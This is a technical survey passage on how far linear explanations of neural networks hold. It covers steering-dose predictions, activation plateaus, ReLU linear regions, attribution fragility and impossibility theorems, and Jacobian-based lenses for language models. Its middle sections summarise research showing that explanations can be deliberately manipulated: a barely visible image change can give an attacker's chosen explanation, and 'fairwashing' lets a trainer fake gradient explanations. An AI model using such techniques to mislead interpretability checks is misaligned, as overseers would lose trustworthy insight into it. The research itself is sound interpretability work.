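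Linear reasoning can also compare directions well after proportionality has become doubtful. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) considers 14 directions that lie between a probe's direction (the one a linear classifier uses to detect a concept) and $\Delta\mu$, the difference between two groups' mean activations. It pushes along each direction as hard as a fixed limit on side effects allows. If behaviour depends only on the component along $\Delta\mu$, the effect relative to $\Delta\mu$ itself is

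$$\frac{\text{allowed strength of } w}{\text{allowed strength of } \Delta\mu}\times\cos(w, \Delta\mu).$$

This prediction had a correlation of 0.91–1.00 with the measured effects in all six cases, although it was too low in two places. The probe's direction steers weakly because it has a cosine of only 0.25–0.46 with $\Delta\mu$ and can be pushed only 1.3–1.5 times as hard as $\Delta\mu$. The prediction takes the allowed strengths from measured side-effect curves and needs one measured steering effect to set the scale. Its success therefore shows that linear reasoning can rank directions at comparable doses, but not that doubling a dose doubles the effect.

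### Several pushes at once

Steering can also combine pushes at different places in a model. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) extends the quadratic bound to this case. Let $\beta$ be the list of push strengths, $F(\beta)$ the actual change in the chosen outputs over a set of prompts, and $G$ the Jacobian of $F$ at zero strength, so $G\beta$ is the linear prediction. The energy $E(\beta)$ is the squared length of everything added to the activations, averaged over prompts.

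Suppose the size of a push is the square root of its energy, and the second derivative of $F$ is at most $L$ for every combination with energy up to $\kappa$. Zhang proves that within this "energy ball"

$$\|F(\beta) - G\beta\| \le \frac{L}{2}E(\beta).$$

Therefore, if the linear model predicts that a combination will miss its target by some amount, the real miss exceeds that amount by at most $L\kappa/2$. Unlike the cubic radius, this bound is a guarantee, but using it requires knowing $L$. Zhang doesn't estimate $L$ for any model, so the theorem doesn't give a safe energy for any real model.

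Zhang's experiments offer some indirect evidence on how well the linear predictions hold. Zhang chooses up to eight places to push, uses the linear model to set the strengths, and runs the real network with those pushes. The next table gives the remaining distance to the target as a share of the required change, so 0 is a perfect result and 1 is the result of doing nothing. The name task uses GPT-2 small, and the multiple-choice tasks use Qwen3-4B.

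| How the places are chosen | Names | Humanities questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| By linear prediction (Driver-OMP) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| By trying candidates in the real model | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| At random | 0.75 | 1.21 | 1.17 |

A remaining distance of 0.20 combines two errors. Eight pushes may be unable to reach the target even according to the linear model, and the real network may not respond as the linear model predicts. The randomly chosen pushes show the second error more clearly. Zhang's fitting method never picks strengths that the linear model expects to do worse than no push, yet on the multiple-choice questions these pushes did worse than that on average. The linear model must therefore have been wrong by at least 21% and 17% of the required change. The second row is more encouraging, because those strengths also came from a linear fit and the best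 combinations landed within 2% of the target. However, each run used only eight questions, and the same questions were used for fitting.

Zhang also measured responses at ten strengths, from −1 to 2 times the fitted one. For refusal in Qwen3-1.7B, the response rose with every increase in strength on all 48 curves. However, a curve that always rises may not be straight, and these pushes were weak, falling 77–93% short of the required change at the fitted strength.

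None of the refusal pushes passed a reversal test, which requires the opposite push to move a harmful prompt's score at least two-thirds of the way to a harmless prompt's score. These failures provide little evidence about linearity, because a perfectly linear response as weak as this one would also fail.

Zhang also tried correcting the dose by feedback, as control engineers would. The controller starts at zero, measures the average output, and changes the dose in proportion to the remaining error. This can make up for a wrong slope, but not for a direction that hardly moves the output the right way. With directions taken from the evaluation prompts, the better of Zhang's two selection methods reached 46 of 48 targets on humanities questions and 47 of 48 on science questions, after about four measurements each. With directions averaged over other prompts, the same method reached only 8 and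 7.

### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

The changes described so far are gradual, but researchers have also found places where small pushes barely change the output and a slightly larger one changes it abruptly. Heimersheim and Mendel described these "activation plateaus" in GPT-2 in *Interim research report* (2024). Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues then studied them in models with up to 7 billion parameters in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024).

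Janiak and colleagues took the activations of two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 steps, rerunning the rest of the model each time. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as its last word, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, then stayed nearly constant again. Between two similar prompts, about a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed almost linearly. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, and randomly initialised models had none. Other model families, except Gemma, gave similar results.

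Gates inside the network still change sign within the flat regions. A path between two dissimilar prompts typically crossed one sharp boundary, but hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign along the path. A frozen map would change each time a gate did, so the number of gate changes is a poor measure of how far the output stays predictable.

A radius computed from local derivatives is especially unreliable when the response starts on a plateau. For example, the response $0.01r + \sigma(20(r-1))$, measured from its value at zero, is nearly flat until it jumps by about 1 around $r = 1$. The jump contributes almost nothing to the first three derivatives at $r = 0$. With a tolerance of 50%, the cubic formula therefore gives a radius of about 43, but at $r = 2$ the true response is 51 times the linear prediction.

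There is also evidence that pushes in opposite directions have unequal effects. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Lindsey that removing a feature affected a model's performance significantly more than doubling it did. These changes are equal in size and opposite in sign, so their effects would be equal in size if the response were proportional. Reducing a feature also changed the output almost as much as removing it. The same paper found that artificial activations built from features lack plateaus like those around real activations, so a dose-response curve measured from an artificial starting point may be misleading.

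One proposed explanation is error correction. If a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, the concepts interfere slightly, and later layers may need to suppress small disturbances while letting real signals through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a consequence of this idea in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. They rotated activations at an early layer and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. They compared this angle for directions that represent single concepts, such as wealth or gender, and for mixtures of two.

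Let $x$ and $y$ be the components of a mixture of two directions at the threshold, each divided by the push that direction needs alone. The results fit $x^p + y^p = 1$. If the response depended only on the length of $Jd$, $p$ would be 2 for any Jacobian. Random directions gave about 2, but concept directions had a median of 2.3, so their mixtures need a slightly larger push than $p = 2$ would predict. For example, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go about 5% further than either alone. This difference fits the error-correction account, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could instead reflect a general robustness that training produces.

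Shinkle and Heimersheim say in *Activation plateaus* (2025) that these flat stretches have implications for steering. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues followed this up in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026). They moved activations around circles, which keeps their length constant, and measured how fast the output of a few later layers changed. Real activations sat in regions where the output changed slowly, separated by barriers where it changed quickly. They call these regions basins, though they are not regions of attraction in the control-theory sense.

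On this account, steering moves an activation over a barrier into another basin. Finlayson and colleagues tested this idea by making Llama 3.1 8B switch from English to Chinese. Their method chooses the steering strength separately for each activation, so that the activation lands at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. The next table shows how often the model's most likely next token was still in a non-Chinese script.

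| Choice of strength | Wikipedia text | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Aimed at the next basin | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Choosing the strength of a push to reach the next basin worked better than using the tuned strength, and the advantage was larger on text unlike the text used for tuning. The gain on Wikipedia was small, and the best possible strengths did much better than those aimed at the next basin, so the basins account for only part of what makes a push succeed.

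The method also works in the opposite way from a linear prediction, because it starts where small pushes have little effect and looks for a destination where further pushes have the least effect. From a Jacobian computed at either end, one would conclude that the direction from English to Chinese hardly matters, although moving along it changes the language of the output.

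## Does an explanation found at one input hold at others?

A linear explanation computed at one input seldom holds in full at another, even a very similar one. In a small digit classifier, no two of 10,000 test images had the same Jacobian. Two nearly identical pictures can also get the same label from an image classifier but have very different gradient explanations. Single layers of a language model behave more similarly across prompts, but the published measure of this similarity leaves out much of what is needed to make a prediction.

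### Exact regions in ReLU networks

Networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU are the easiest case. As long as no unit's input $z_i$ changes sign, each unit keeps multiplying its input by the same factor, either 1 or 0, so the network is exactly a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share one pattern of signs form a region with flat sides, and the Jacobian is the same everywhere inside it.

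The distance to the nearest side follows from a short calculation. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $z_i$ with respect to the network's input. Inside the region,

$$z_i(x_0 + d) = z_i(x_0) + g_i\cdot d,$$

so unit $i$ reaches zero when $g_i \cdot d = -z_i(x_0)$. The size of $g_i\cdot d$ is at most $|g_i||d|$, so $d$ must have a length of at least $|z_i|/|g_i|$, and a step directly along or against $g_i$ needs exactly that length. The region ends where the first unit switches:

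$$\text{distance} = \min_i \frac{|z_i|}{|g_i|}.$$

The formula also works for units in later layers. Their gradients change when an earlier unit switches, but by then the step has already left the region. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) proves the formula, and *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) also uses it.

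For example, a network with two inputs might output $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, where $z_1 = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 6$ and $z_2 = x_1 - 0.5$. At the point (1, 1), $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0.5$. The gradients of $z_1$ and $z_2$ have lengths 5 and 1, so the point is 1/5 = 0.2 from where the first unit switches off and 0.5/1 = 0.5 from where the second does. The first unit is closer to switching, even though its value is further from zero, because its value changes faster as the input moves.

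The Jacobian is [4, 4] at (1, 1) and [1, 0] beyond the first unit's boundary. A step of 0.2 from (1, 1) straight towards that boundary lowers the output by 1.12, exactly as the Jacobian at (1, 1) predicts. A step of 0.3 lowers it by 1.18, but the predicted drop is 1.68. In the opposite direction neither unit switches, so the prediction is exact at any distance.

The formula therefore gives the smallest step at which the explanation can stop being exact, though it may still be useful beyond that. With a tolerance of 10%, the operating region in this example extends slightly past the boundary, to 0.225. In larger networks it may extend much further past the boundary, because one unit among thousands may contribute very little to the Jacobian. As the previous section described, activations in language models can cross hundreds of such boundaries while the output barely changes.

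### How large the regions are

In practice, the regions where a linear explanation is exact are tiny. Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested it on 10,000 images. The median distance from an image to the nearest boundary of its region was 0.0006. When only the most sensitive pixel was changed, the median change needed to reach a boundary was 0.0053, which is little more than one of 255 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. All 10,000 images lay in different regions, each with its own Jacobian.

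Hanin and Rolnick explain why the regions shrink as networks grow. They prove that in a randomly initialised network with $N$ units, the average distance to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by $N$. In their experiments on MNIST, this distance stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ throughout training, and a straight line through the input space crossed roughly $N$ regions. That is far fewer than the theoretical maximum, which can grow exponentially with $N$. Even so, in a network with 1,000 units, the nearest boundary is on average only around 0.001 away.

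Training can enlarge the regions. Lee and colleagues added a penalty that pushes boundaries away from the training images, which raised the median distance to 0.0092 without reducing accuracy, and to 0.0297 with accuracy one percentage point lower. Even then, the 10,000 test images occupied 8,523 regions. They also tested the penalty on photographs, sampling points around each image because the 18-layer network was too large for the exact calculation. The penalty reduced the typical change in the gradient by only about 6%.

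*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) uses a similar penalty, but to guarantee that small changes to an image cannot alter its classification. The penalty was necessary because the linear regions in normally trained networks were too small for any meaningful guarantee.

### Why transformers have no exact regions

GELU, a smooth function common in language models, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. Its slope changes continuously, so no part of the curve is exactly straight, and there is no boundary between straight pieces to compute a distance to.

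The difference from ReLU can still be small in practice. The ReLU's tangent at an input of 3 is exact for inputs down to zero. The GELU's tangent at 3 is only approximate, but its error stays below 7% of the predicted change over the same range. A smooth network therefore has an operating region only for a chosen error tolerance, as in the section on control engineering.

Softmax also has no regions where a linear explanation is exact. Each attention weight depends on every score, and its slope changes as the scores do, except when the same number is added to all the scores, which leaves every weight unchanged. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2025) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don’t Learn Additive Models* that transformers are structurally unable to represent the linear or additive functions that attribution methods use to approximate them. An additive explanation of a transformer may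 be accurate near one input, but it can't be exactly right everywhere. The paper proposes approximating transformers with SLALOM instead, which is designed to match how they work.

### Similar pictures with different explanations

Between 2017 and 2019, several groups showed how much gradient explanations of image classifiers can change between inputs that look the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, randomly raised or lowered every pixel of 512 photographs by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The classifier kept its label and most of its confidence. But for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels were still in the top 1,000.

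Random noise mostly changed small patches of the maps and left their overall shape intact. Deliberately chosen noise changed them more. In one example, it moved the area marked most important from a truck to a cloud above it, though the classifier still recognised a truck.

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) found similar instability in explanations of a digit classifier when random noise was added to the input. The worst affected method was LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs around an input and does not use gradients. Avoiding gradients therefore does not by itself make explanations stable.

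Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can slightly alter an image to give it an explanation of the attacker's choosing. They took two photographs, such as one of a dog and one of a cat, and searched for a barely visible change to the dog photograph that would give it the cat photograph's explanation while leaving the network's output almost unchanged. This worked for six explanation methods on 100 images each. No classification changed, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001.

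Ghorbani and colleagues stress that each map correctly gives the network's sensitivity to tiny changes at its own input, and that the maps differ because the sensitivities do. The experiments therefore do not contradict the tiny-change claim from the first section, but they refute the other-inputs claim, even for inputs that a person could not tell apart.

### Curvature as the cause

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the instability with the Hessian $H$. If the input moves by a small $\delta$, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$. In the simplest case the score is $q(w\cdot x)$ for a list of weights $w$ and a single nonlinear function $q$. The relative change in each feature's importance is then

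$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\,q''(w\cdot x)}{q'(w\cdot x)}.$$

The number of input features matters because many small changes can add up in $w\cdot\delta$. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and 10,000 equal entries of 0.01. Raising every feature by 0.01 makes $w\cdot\delta$ equal to 1. If each feature instead goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and $w\cdot\delta$ is typically about 0.01 in size.

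This example shows why chosen noise is more powerful than random noise, but not why the explanation highlights different pixels. With a single unit, the importance of every feature changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if the network has at least two units that respond to different combinations of inputs. The two-unit network above meets this condition, and its gradient changes from [4, 4] to [1, 0] across a boundary.

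Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. The inputs that produce one particular output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. They scale the gradient to length 1, call it $n$, and prove that between two points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface

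$$|n(p) - n(p_0)| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, D(p, p_0),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby and $D$ is the distance along the surface. This resembles the Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian in the section on control engineering, except that it covers only the gradient's direction. The surfaces of a ReLU network have kinks, where the curvature is unlimited.

Their remedy is to compute the explanation from a smoothed copy of the network, in which each ReLU becomes a softplus, $\log(1 + e^{\beta z})/\beta$. Smaller values of $\beta$ make the bends rounder, and a value of about 1 worked well. Smoothing the network recovered much of the original explanation from manipulated images and needed one forward and one backward pass. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes.

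Smoothing makes the explanation more stable but less accurate at the point itself. In the two-unit network, the true gradient is [4, 4] at (1, 1) and [1, 0] at the point 0.3 away. Smoothing with $\beta = 1$ changes these to [2.8, 2.9] and [1.7, 1.5]. The two explanations are now much more alike, but the one at (1, 1) underestimates the response to even very small changes by about 30%, because it describes the smoothed network rather than the one in use.

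*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) assumes that real data fill only a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. It shows that a function's values on that surface do not constrain its derivatives perpendicular to the surface. For example, if the two inputs are always equal in real data, the functions $x_1$ and $11x_1 - 10x_2$ agree on every real example, but their gradients are [1, 0] and [11, −10]. Someone who trains a model can therefore produce almost any gradient explanation without changing the model's outputs on real data.

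Explanations can also mislead without an attacker. The data doesn't determine those derivatives, so a gradient may mostly reflect the network's response to input changes that never occur. The experiments used image classifiers from the 2010s, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how much explanations of current language models vary.

### What an attribution cannot establish

Integrated Gradients adds up slopes from a baseline to the input. SHAP, another popular method, averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others. Both methods therefore depend on how the model behaves away from the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can make such methods less reliable for describing the model's behavior near the input.

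Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- It is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- It is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

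Suppose a user wants to tell apart two behaviours near the input, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. The user sees only the attributions. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the lowest over all models with the second. Then, for any rule the user follows,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

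Tossing a coin meets the bound exactly, because it is right half the time for both falling and rising models. If a rule is right at least 90% of the time for every falling model, there are rising models for which it is right at most 10% of the time, or arbitrarily close to 10%.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. One model is $x/2$. Another rises with slope 1 until $x = 1.5$, then falls with slope −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature gets an attribution of 1 in both. Yet near the input, the first model is rising and the second is falling. The proof works in the same way, because whatever the model does near the input, one can choose its behaviour further away to produce any attribution.

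The result limits what attributions can guarantee. It does not imply that they mislead for most models, and a user who knows that a model is nearly linear can rule out the cases where attributions mislead. But attributions also fail on functions that are not contrived. Bilodeau and colleagues considered the family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

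They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and used each method to answer two questions about changes of up to 10% of a feature's range: whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output depends noticeably on the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, which may be too fine a division for any method to do well.

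The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, though how small depends on the model. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on many altered inputs and looking at the results. This fits the timings for attribution patching, where direct measurements often took less time than elaborate corrections.

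*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one score per feature can't model even very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Scores for groups of features can model them, which suggests that some failures come from representing an interaction between features as separate scores.

### The same layer at different prompts

A single layer of a language model is closer to linear than the whole network, so its Jacobians might change less from one prompt to another. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, by Julian Skifstad, Xinyue Annie Yang and Glen Chou, tested this in several models. The Jacobians describe how the last token's activation at one layer responds to a change in its activation at the previous layer.

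As the first section mentioned, a few strong directions dominate each of these matrices. To compare two Jacobians $W$ and $X$, the paper takes the $m$ largest singular values of each, in the diagonal matrices $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_X$, and the matching output directions, $U_W$ and $U_X$. The similarity score is

$$\text{sim}_m(W, X) = \frac{\|(U_W\Sigma_W)^T U_X\Sigma_X\|_*}{\|\Sigma_W\|_F\,\|\Sigma_X\|_F}.$$

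The star norm is the sum of the singular values, and the $F$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 when the leading output directions match and have the same relative strengths, and 0 when the directions are perpendicular.

In Gemma-2-2B, the score for 50 arbitrary prompts reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For related prompts, such as several about clouds, the score was more even across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. Jacobians from different kinds of text, such as computer code and Japanese, were also somewhat similar, though less so than Jacobians from the same kind of text.

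These values are well above chance, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But they are a modest basis for prediction. With only one leading direction, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two output directions, so a score of 0.8 means an angle of 37 degrees and 0.5 means 60. If the predicted response is 60 degrees off, the error is at least 87% of the real response's length, even if the prediction has the best possible length.

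The score also ignores three things that affect predictions: the input directions, the sign and the overall strength. Consider

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$W$ responds only to the first input, while $X$ responds only to the second, with the opposite sign and ten times the strength. Their outputs lie along the same line, so their similarity is 1. Two layers with a perfect score can therefore respond differently to almost every change in the input. A score that included the input directions $V$, for instance by comparing the full products $U\Sigma V^T$, would detect the differences in input and sign. To detect the difference in strength, the score would also have to leave the strengths unnormalised.

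Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a contribution from attention and the MLP. The score for the leading directions omits the identity part, which is the same for every prompt. Where that part accounts for most of the response, the score may understate how well one prompt's Jacobian predicts the model's behaviour on another.

Networks with similar layers may still not be similar overall, because differences can build up when the chain rule multiplies the layers' Jacobians. This may be why the long-range Jacobians of Ostrow and colleagues agree so poorly.

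### A bound on the accumulated error

Skifstad, Yang and Chou also bound how far activations can drift from a reference when a controller relies on Jacobians computed there. The reference is the mean activation at each layer over a set of prompts. Let $\delta_k$ be the deviation from it at layer $k$, $A_k$ the Jacobian and $K_k$ a matrix that sets how strongly the controller corrects a deviation. Then

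$$\delta_{k+1} = (A_k - K_k)\,\delta_k + r_k - \varepsilon_k.$$

Here $r_k$ is the remainder. The term $\varepsilon_k$ is needed because a layer does not send the mean activation exactly to the next layer's mean. If the remainder satisfies $|r_k| \le L_k|\delta_k|^2/2$, as in the section on control engineering, then

$$|\delta_{k+1}| \le \|A_k - K_k\|\,|\delta_k| + \frac{L_k}{2}|\delta_k|^2 + |\varepsilon_k|.$$

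The paper's theorem links these steps across all layers. Suppose $\|A_k - K_k\|$ is 0.5, $L_k$ is 0.2 and $\varepsilon_k$ is zero. A deviation of 1 is then at most 0.6 after one layer and 0.34 after two. For a deviation of 6, however, the bound after one layer is 6.6. The bound guarantees shrinkage only for deviations below 5, because above that the squared term makes it larger than the starting deviation.

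This bound relies heavily on feedback. An explanation on its own has no feedback term $K_k$, and the residual stream copies deviations forward from layer to layer, so there is no general reason for them to shrink. The bound supports reusing Jacobians in a controller, which is a weaker requirement than predicting the uncorrected response.

The constants also come from samples. For each sampled run, the paper measures the remainder and calculates $2|r_k|/|\delta_k|^2$, then uses the largest value at each layer as $L_k$. The resulting limit held at every layer in tests with 10 runs. But the runs used to set $L_k$ satisfy the remainder condition automatically, so only new runs can test the constant. An unusual prompt could produce a larger value. The paper mentions statistical methods that deliberately overestimate such constants, which would give more protection.

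The linearisation error grew for prompts unlike the reference, such as Japanese text tracked against a reference from computer code, or prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. This loosened the limit on tracking error. The actual tracking error stayed stable, which is encouraging for the controller, but the growth in linearisation error means that constants measured on ordinary prompts don't necessarily apply to others.

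### Following sensitivity through a small network

Moon compares operating points with different tools from control engineering. For a small network, let $B$ be the Jacobian from the input to all the hidden units, and $C$ the Jacobian from the hidden units directly to the output. The controllability Gramian, $BB^T$, measures how easily changes in the input excite each hidden unit. The observability Gramian, $C^TC$, measures how strongly each unit directly affects the output. Moon multiplies the two, takes the square roots of the product's eigenvalues and calls them Hankel singular values.

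In control engineering, Hankel singular values describe how a system's past inputs affect its future outputs. A network that processes one input has no such history, so these values reduce to the singular values of $CB$, the Jacobian from input to output. Multiplying two matrices in either order gives the same nonzero eigenvalues, so $BB^TC^TC$ and $(CB)^T(CB)$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The square roots of these eigenvalues are the nonzero singular values of $CB$.

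The method's largest Hankel value is the ordinary largest response per unit length of a tiny input change. Moon's numbers confirm this for a network with two inputs and two outputs, where multiplying the printed $C$ and $B$ gives a matrix with singular values of about 0.198 and 0.003, the same as the reported Hankel values. The method also adds a way to divide the response among hidden units.

The importance assigned to each unit should also be interpreted carefully. In Moon's other example, the network has one input, so $B$ is a single column, and the only mode with a nonzero value is that column scaled to length 1. Each unit's importance is then proportional to the square of its entry in $B$. The ranking depends only on how easily the input excites each unit, and $C$ affects only the overall scale.

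This distorts the result in the first hidden layer. Moon gives its two units importance scores of 0.191 and 0.020, so the first seems almost ten times as important. But following the derivatives through the second layer with the printed weights shows that the first unit accounts for about 69% of the output's response and the second about 31%. The second unit responds less to the input but has a stronger effect on the output, which the ranking doesn't account for.

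Moon's comparison of two input points is more informative. Moon reports a leading value of 0.198 for the two-input network at (0.3, −0.2) and 0.060 at (−2, −2), where several GELU units are saturated. The printed weights reproduce the first value but give about 0.033 at the second point. Sensitivity therefore falls by a factor of about six, rather than the reported factor of about three. The next table shows the full Jacobians calculated from those weights.

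| Effect of a tiny change | At (0.3, −0.2) | At (−2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 on output 1 | 0.097 | 0.003 |
| Input 2 on output 1 | −0.089 | −0.012 |
| Input 1 on output 2 | −0.112 | 0.013 |
| Input 2 on output 2 | 0.096 | −0.028 |

The effects of both inputs on the second output change sign between the two points. For example, a small increase in the second input raises this output at the first point and lowers it at the second. The leading singular value reflects the loss of sensitivity but not the reversal, because singular values are never negative. Applying the first point's explanation at the second point would therefore give the wrong direction for the second output's response to a change in either input alone.

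## What does a linear map averaged over many inputs describe?

An average of many Jacobians describes the average effect of making the same small change to many different inputs. It may not describe the effect on any one input, and it generally differs from the linear map that best fits the network's outputs. The best-known map of this kind is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Experiments on Claude models show that it finds directions that affect the models' answers. There is much less evidence that it describes how a model reached a particular answer.

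### Tangents, averages and regressions

A regression fits a straight line, or the equivalent in many dimensions, to the function's outputs at many inputs. Unlike a tangent or an average Jacobian, it uses no derivatives.

Suppose $f(h) = h^2$, and $h$ is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The slope $2h$ is either 0 or 20, and its average is 2. The regression line passes through both points, (0, 0) and (10, 100), so its slope is 10.

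| Map | Slope | Output at 0 | Output at 10 | Predicted effect of +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tangent at 10 | 20 | −100 | 100 | 2 |
| Average of the tangents | 2 | −10 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Regression | 10 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

The regression gives both outputs exactly, while the average of the tangents gets both wrong. But the average of the tangents better predicts the average effect of a small change to the input. Adding 0.1 to the input raises the output by 0.01 at 0 and by 2.01 at 10, which averages 0.21 over the inputs. The average of the tangents predicts an increase of 0.2, while the regression predicts almost five times the true average. Neither correctly predicts the increase at 0 or at 10.

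LIME, which the previous section mentioned, is a regression over a neighbourhood. It generates altered copies $x_i$ of an input, runs the model on each, and gives copies closer to the original a larger weight $\pi_i$. It then looks for the coefficients $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i\big(f(x_i) - b - w\cdot x_i\big)^2,$$

usually with a further condition that keeps the number of nonzero coefficients small. For text, the altered copies typically have words missing, so LIME describes the effects of deletions and not of tiny changes.

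The tuned lens applies a similar idea to whole layers of a language model. For each layer, researchers train a matrix and a constant so that the transformed activation, once decoded, matches the model's final next-token probabilities. Like least-squares regression, this method fits outputs instead of averaging slopes, but its training objective compares probabilities instead of minimizing squared error.

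### When the average slope equals the regression slope

The two slopes are equal if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. This result is known as Stein's lemma. For one variable with mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and density $p$, the Gaussian formula gives $p'(h) = -(h-\mu)\,p(h)/\sigma^2$. Integrating by parts, and assuming that $f$ doesn't grow too fast,

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(h)(h-\mu)]}{\sigma^2}.$$

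The right-hand side is the covariance of output and input divided by the variance of the input, which is the formula for a regression slope. With many variables, the average Jacobian equals $\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$.

Control engineers use this equality in a method called statistical linearisation. When a nonlinear component receives a random signal, they replace it with the gain that minimises the mean squared error. For example, an actuator might follow commands between −1 and 1 exactly and output −1 or 1 for anything beyond. For Gaussian commands centred on zero, the best gain is the share of commands that fall within the limits. It is 0.95 for a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.68 for 1 and 0.38 for 2, while the slope at zero is always 1. Engineers therefore have to recompute the gain when the size of the signal changes. The gain also depends on the shape of the distribution.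 If the command switches between −2 and 2, the average slope is zero but the regression slope is 0.5.

Stein's lemma also implies that LIME's coefficients would match SmoothGrad's averaged gradients if LIME drew its copies from a Gaussian around the input and weighted them equally. Both would then depend on how widely the copies are spread. For the Swish function at −4, a standard deviation of 1 gives a slope of −0.054, almost the same as the tangent's, while a standard deviation of 3 reverses the explanation's sign, giving a slope of +0.066.

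For $f = h^2$, the two slopes differ by the third central moment, $\mathbb{E}[(h-\mu)^3]$, divided by the variance. In the example above this is 72/9 = 8, the difference between 2 and 10. The slopes differ because the rare large value makes the distribution lopsided. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would give 2 for both slopes.

In a transformer, the average derivative and the regression slope differ for another reason, even if every activation is Gaussian. The output depends on activations at other positions as well as on $h$. Suppose the output is $h + 3c$, where $c$ is an activation at another position with the same variance as $h$ and a correlation of 0.5 with it. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 1, because it holds $c$ fixed. But when $h$ is higher by 1, $c$ is on average higher by 0.5, so the regression slope is $1 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5$, which includes part of the effect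 of $c$.

### From an activation to a list of words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens as a way to list the words that an activation disposes a model to say, immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues compute

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; s\,\ge\, t}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

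Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $z_s$ is the residual stream at the end of the model at position $s \ge t$. The average is over $t$, $s$ and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Averaging over prompts is meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from the word's use in a particular prompt. The result is one matrix per layer, which is used for every prompt.

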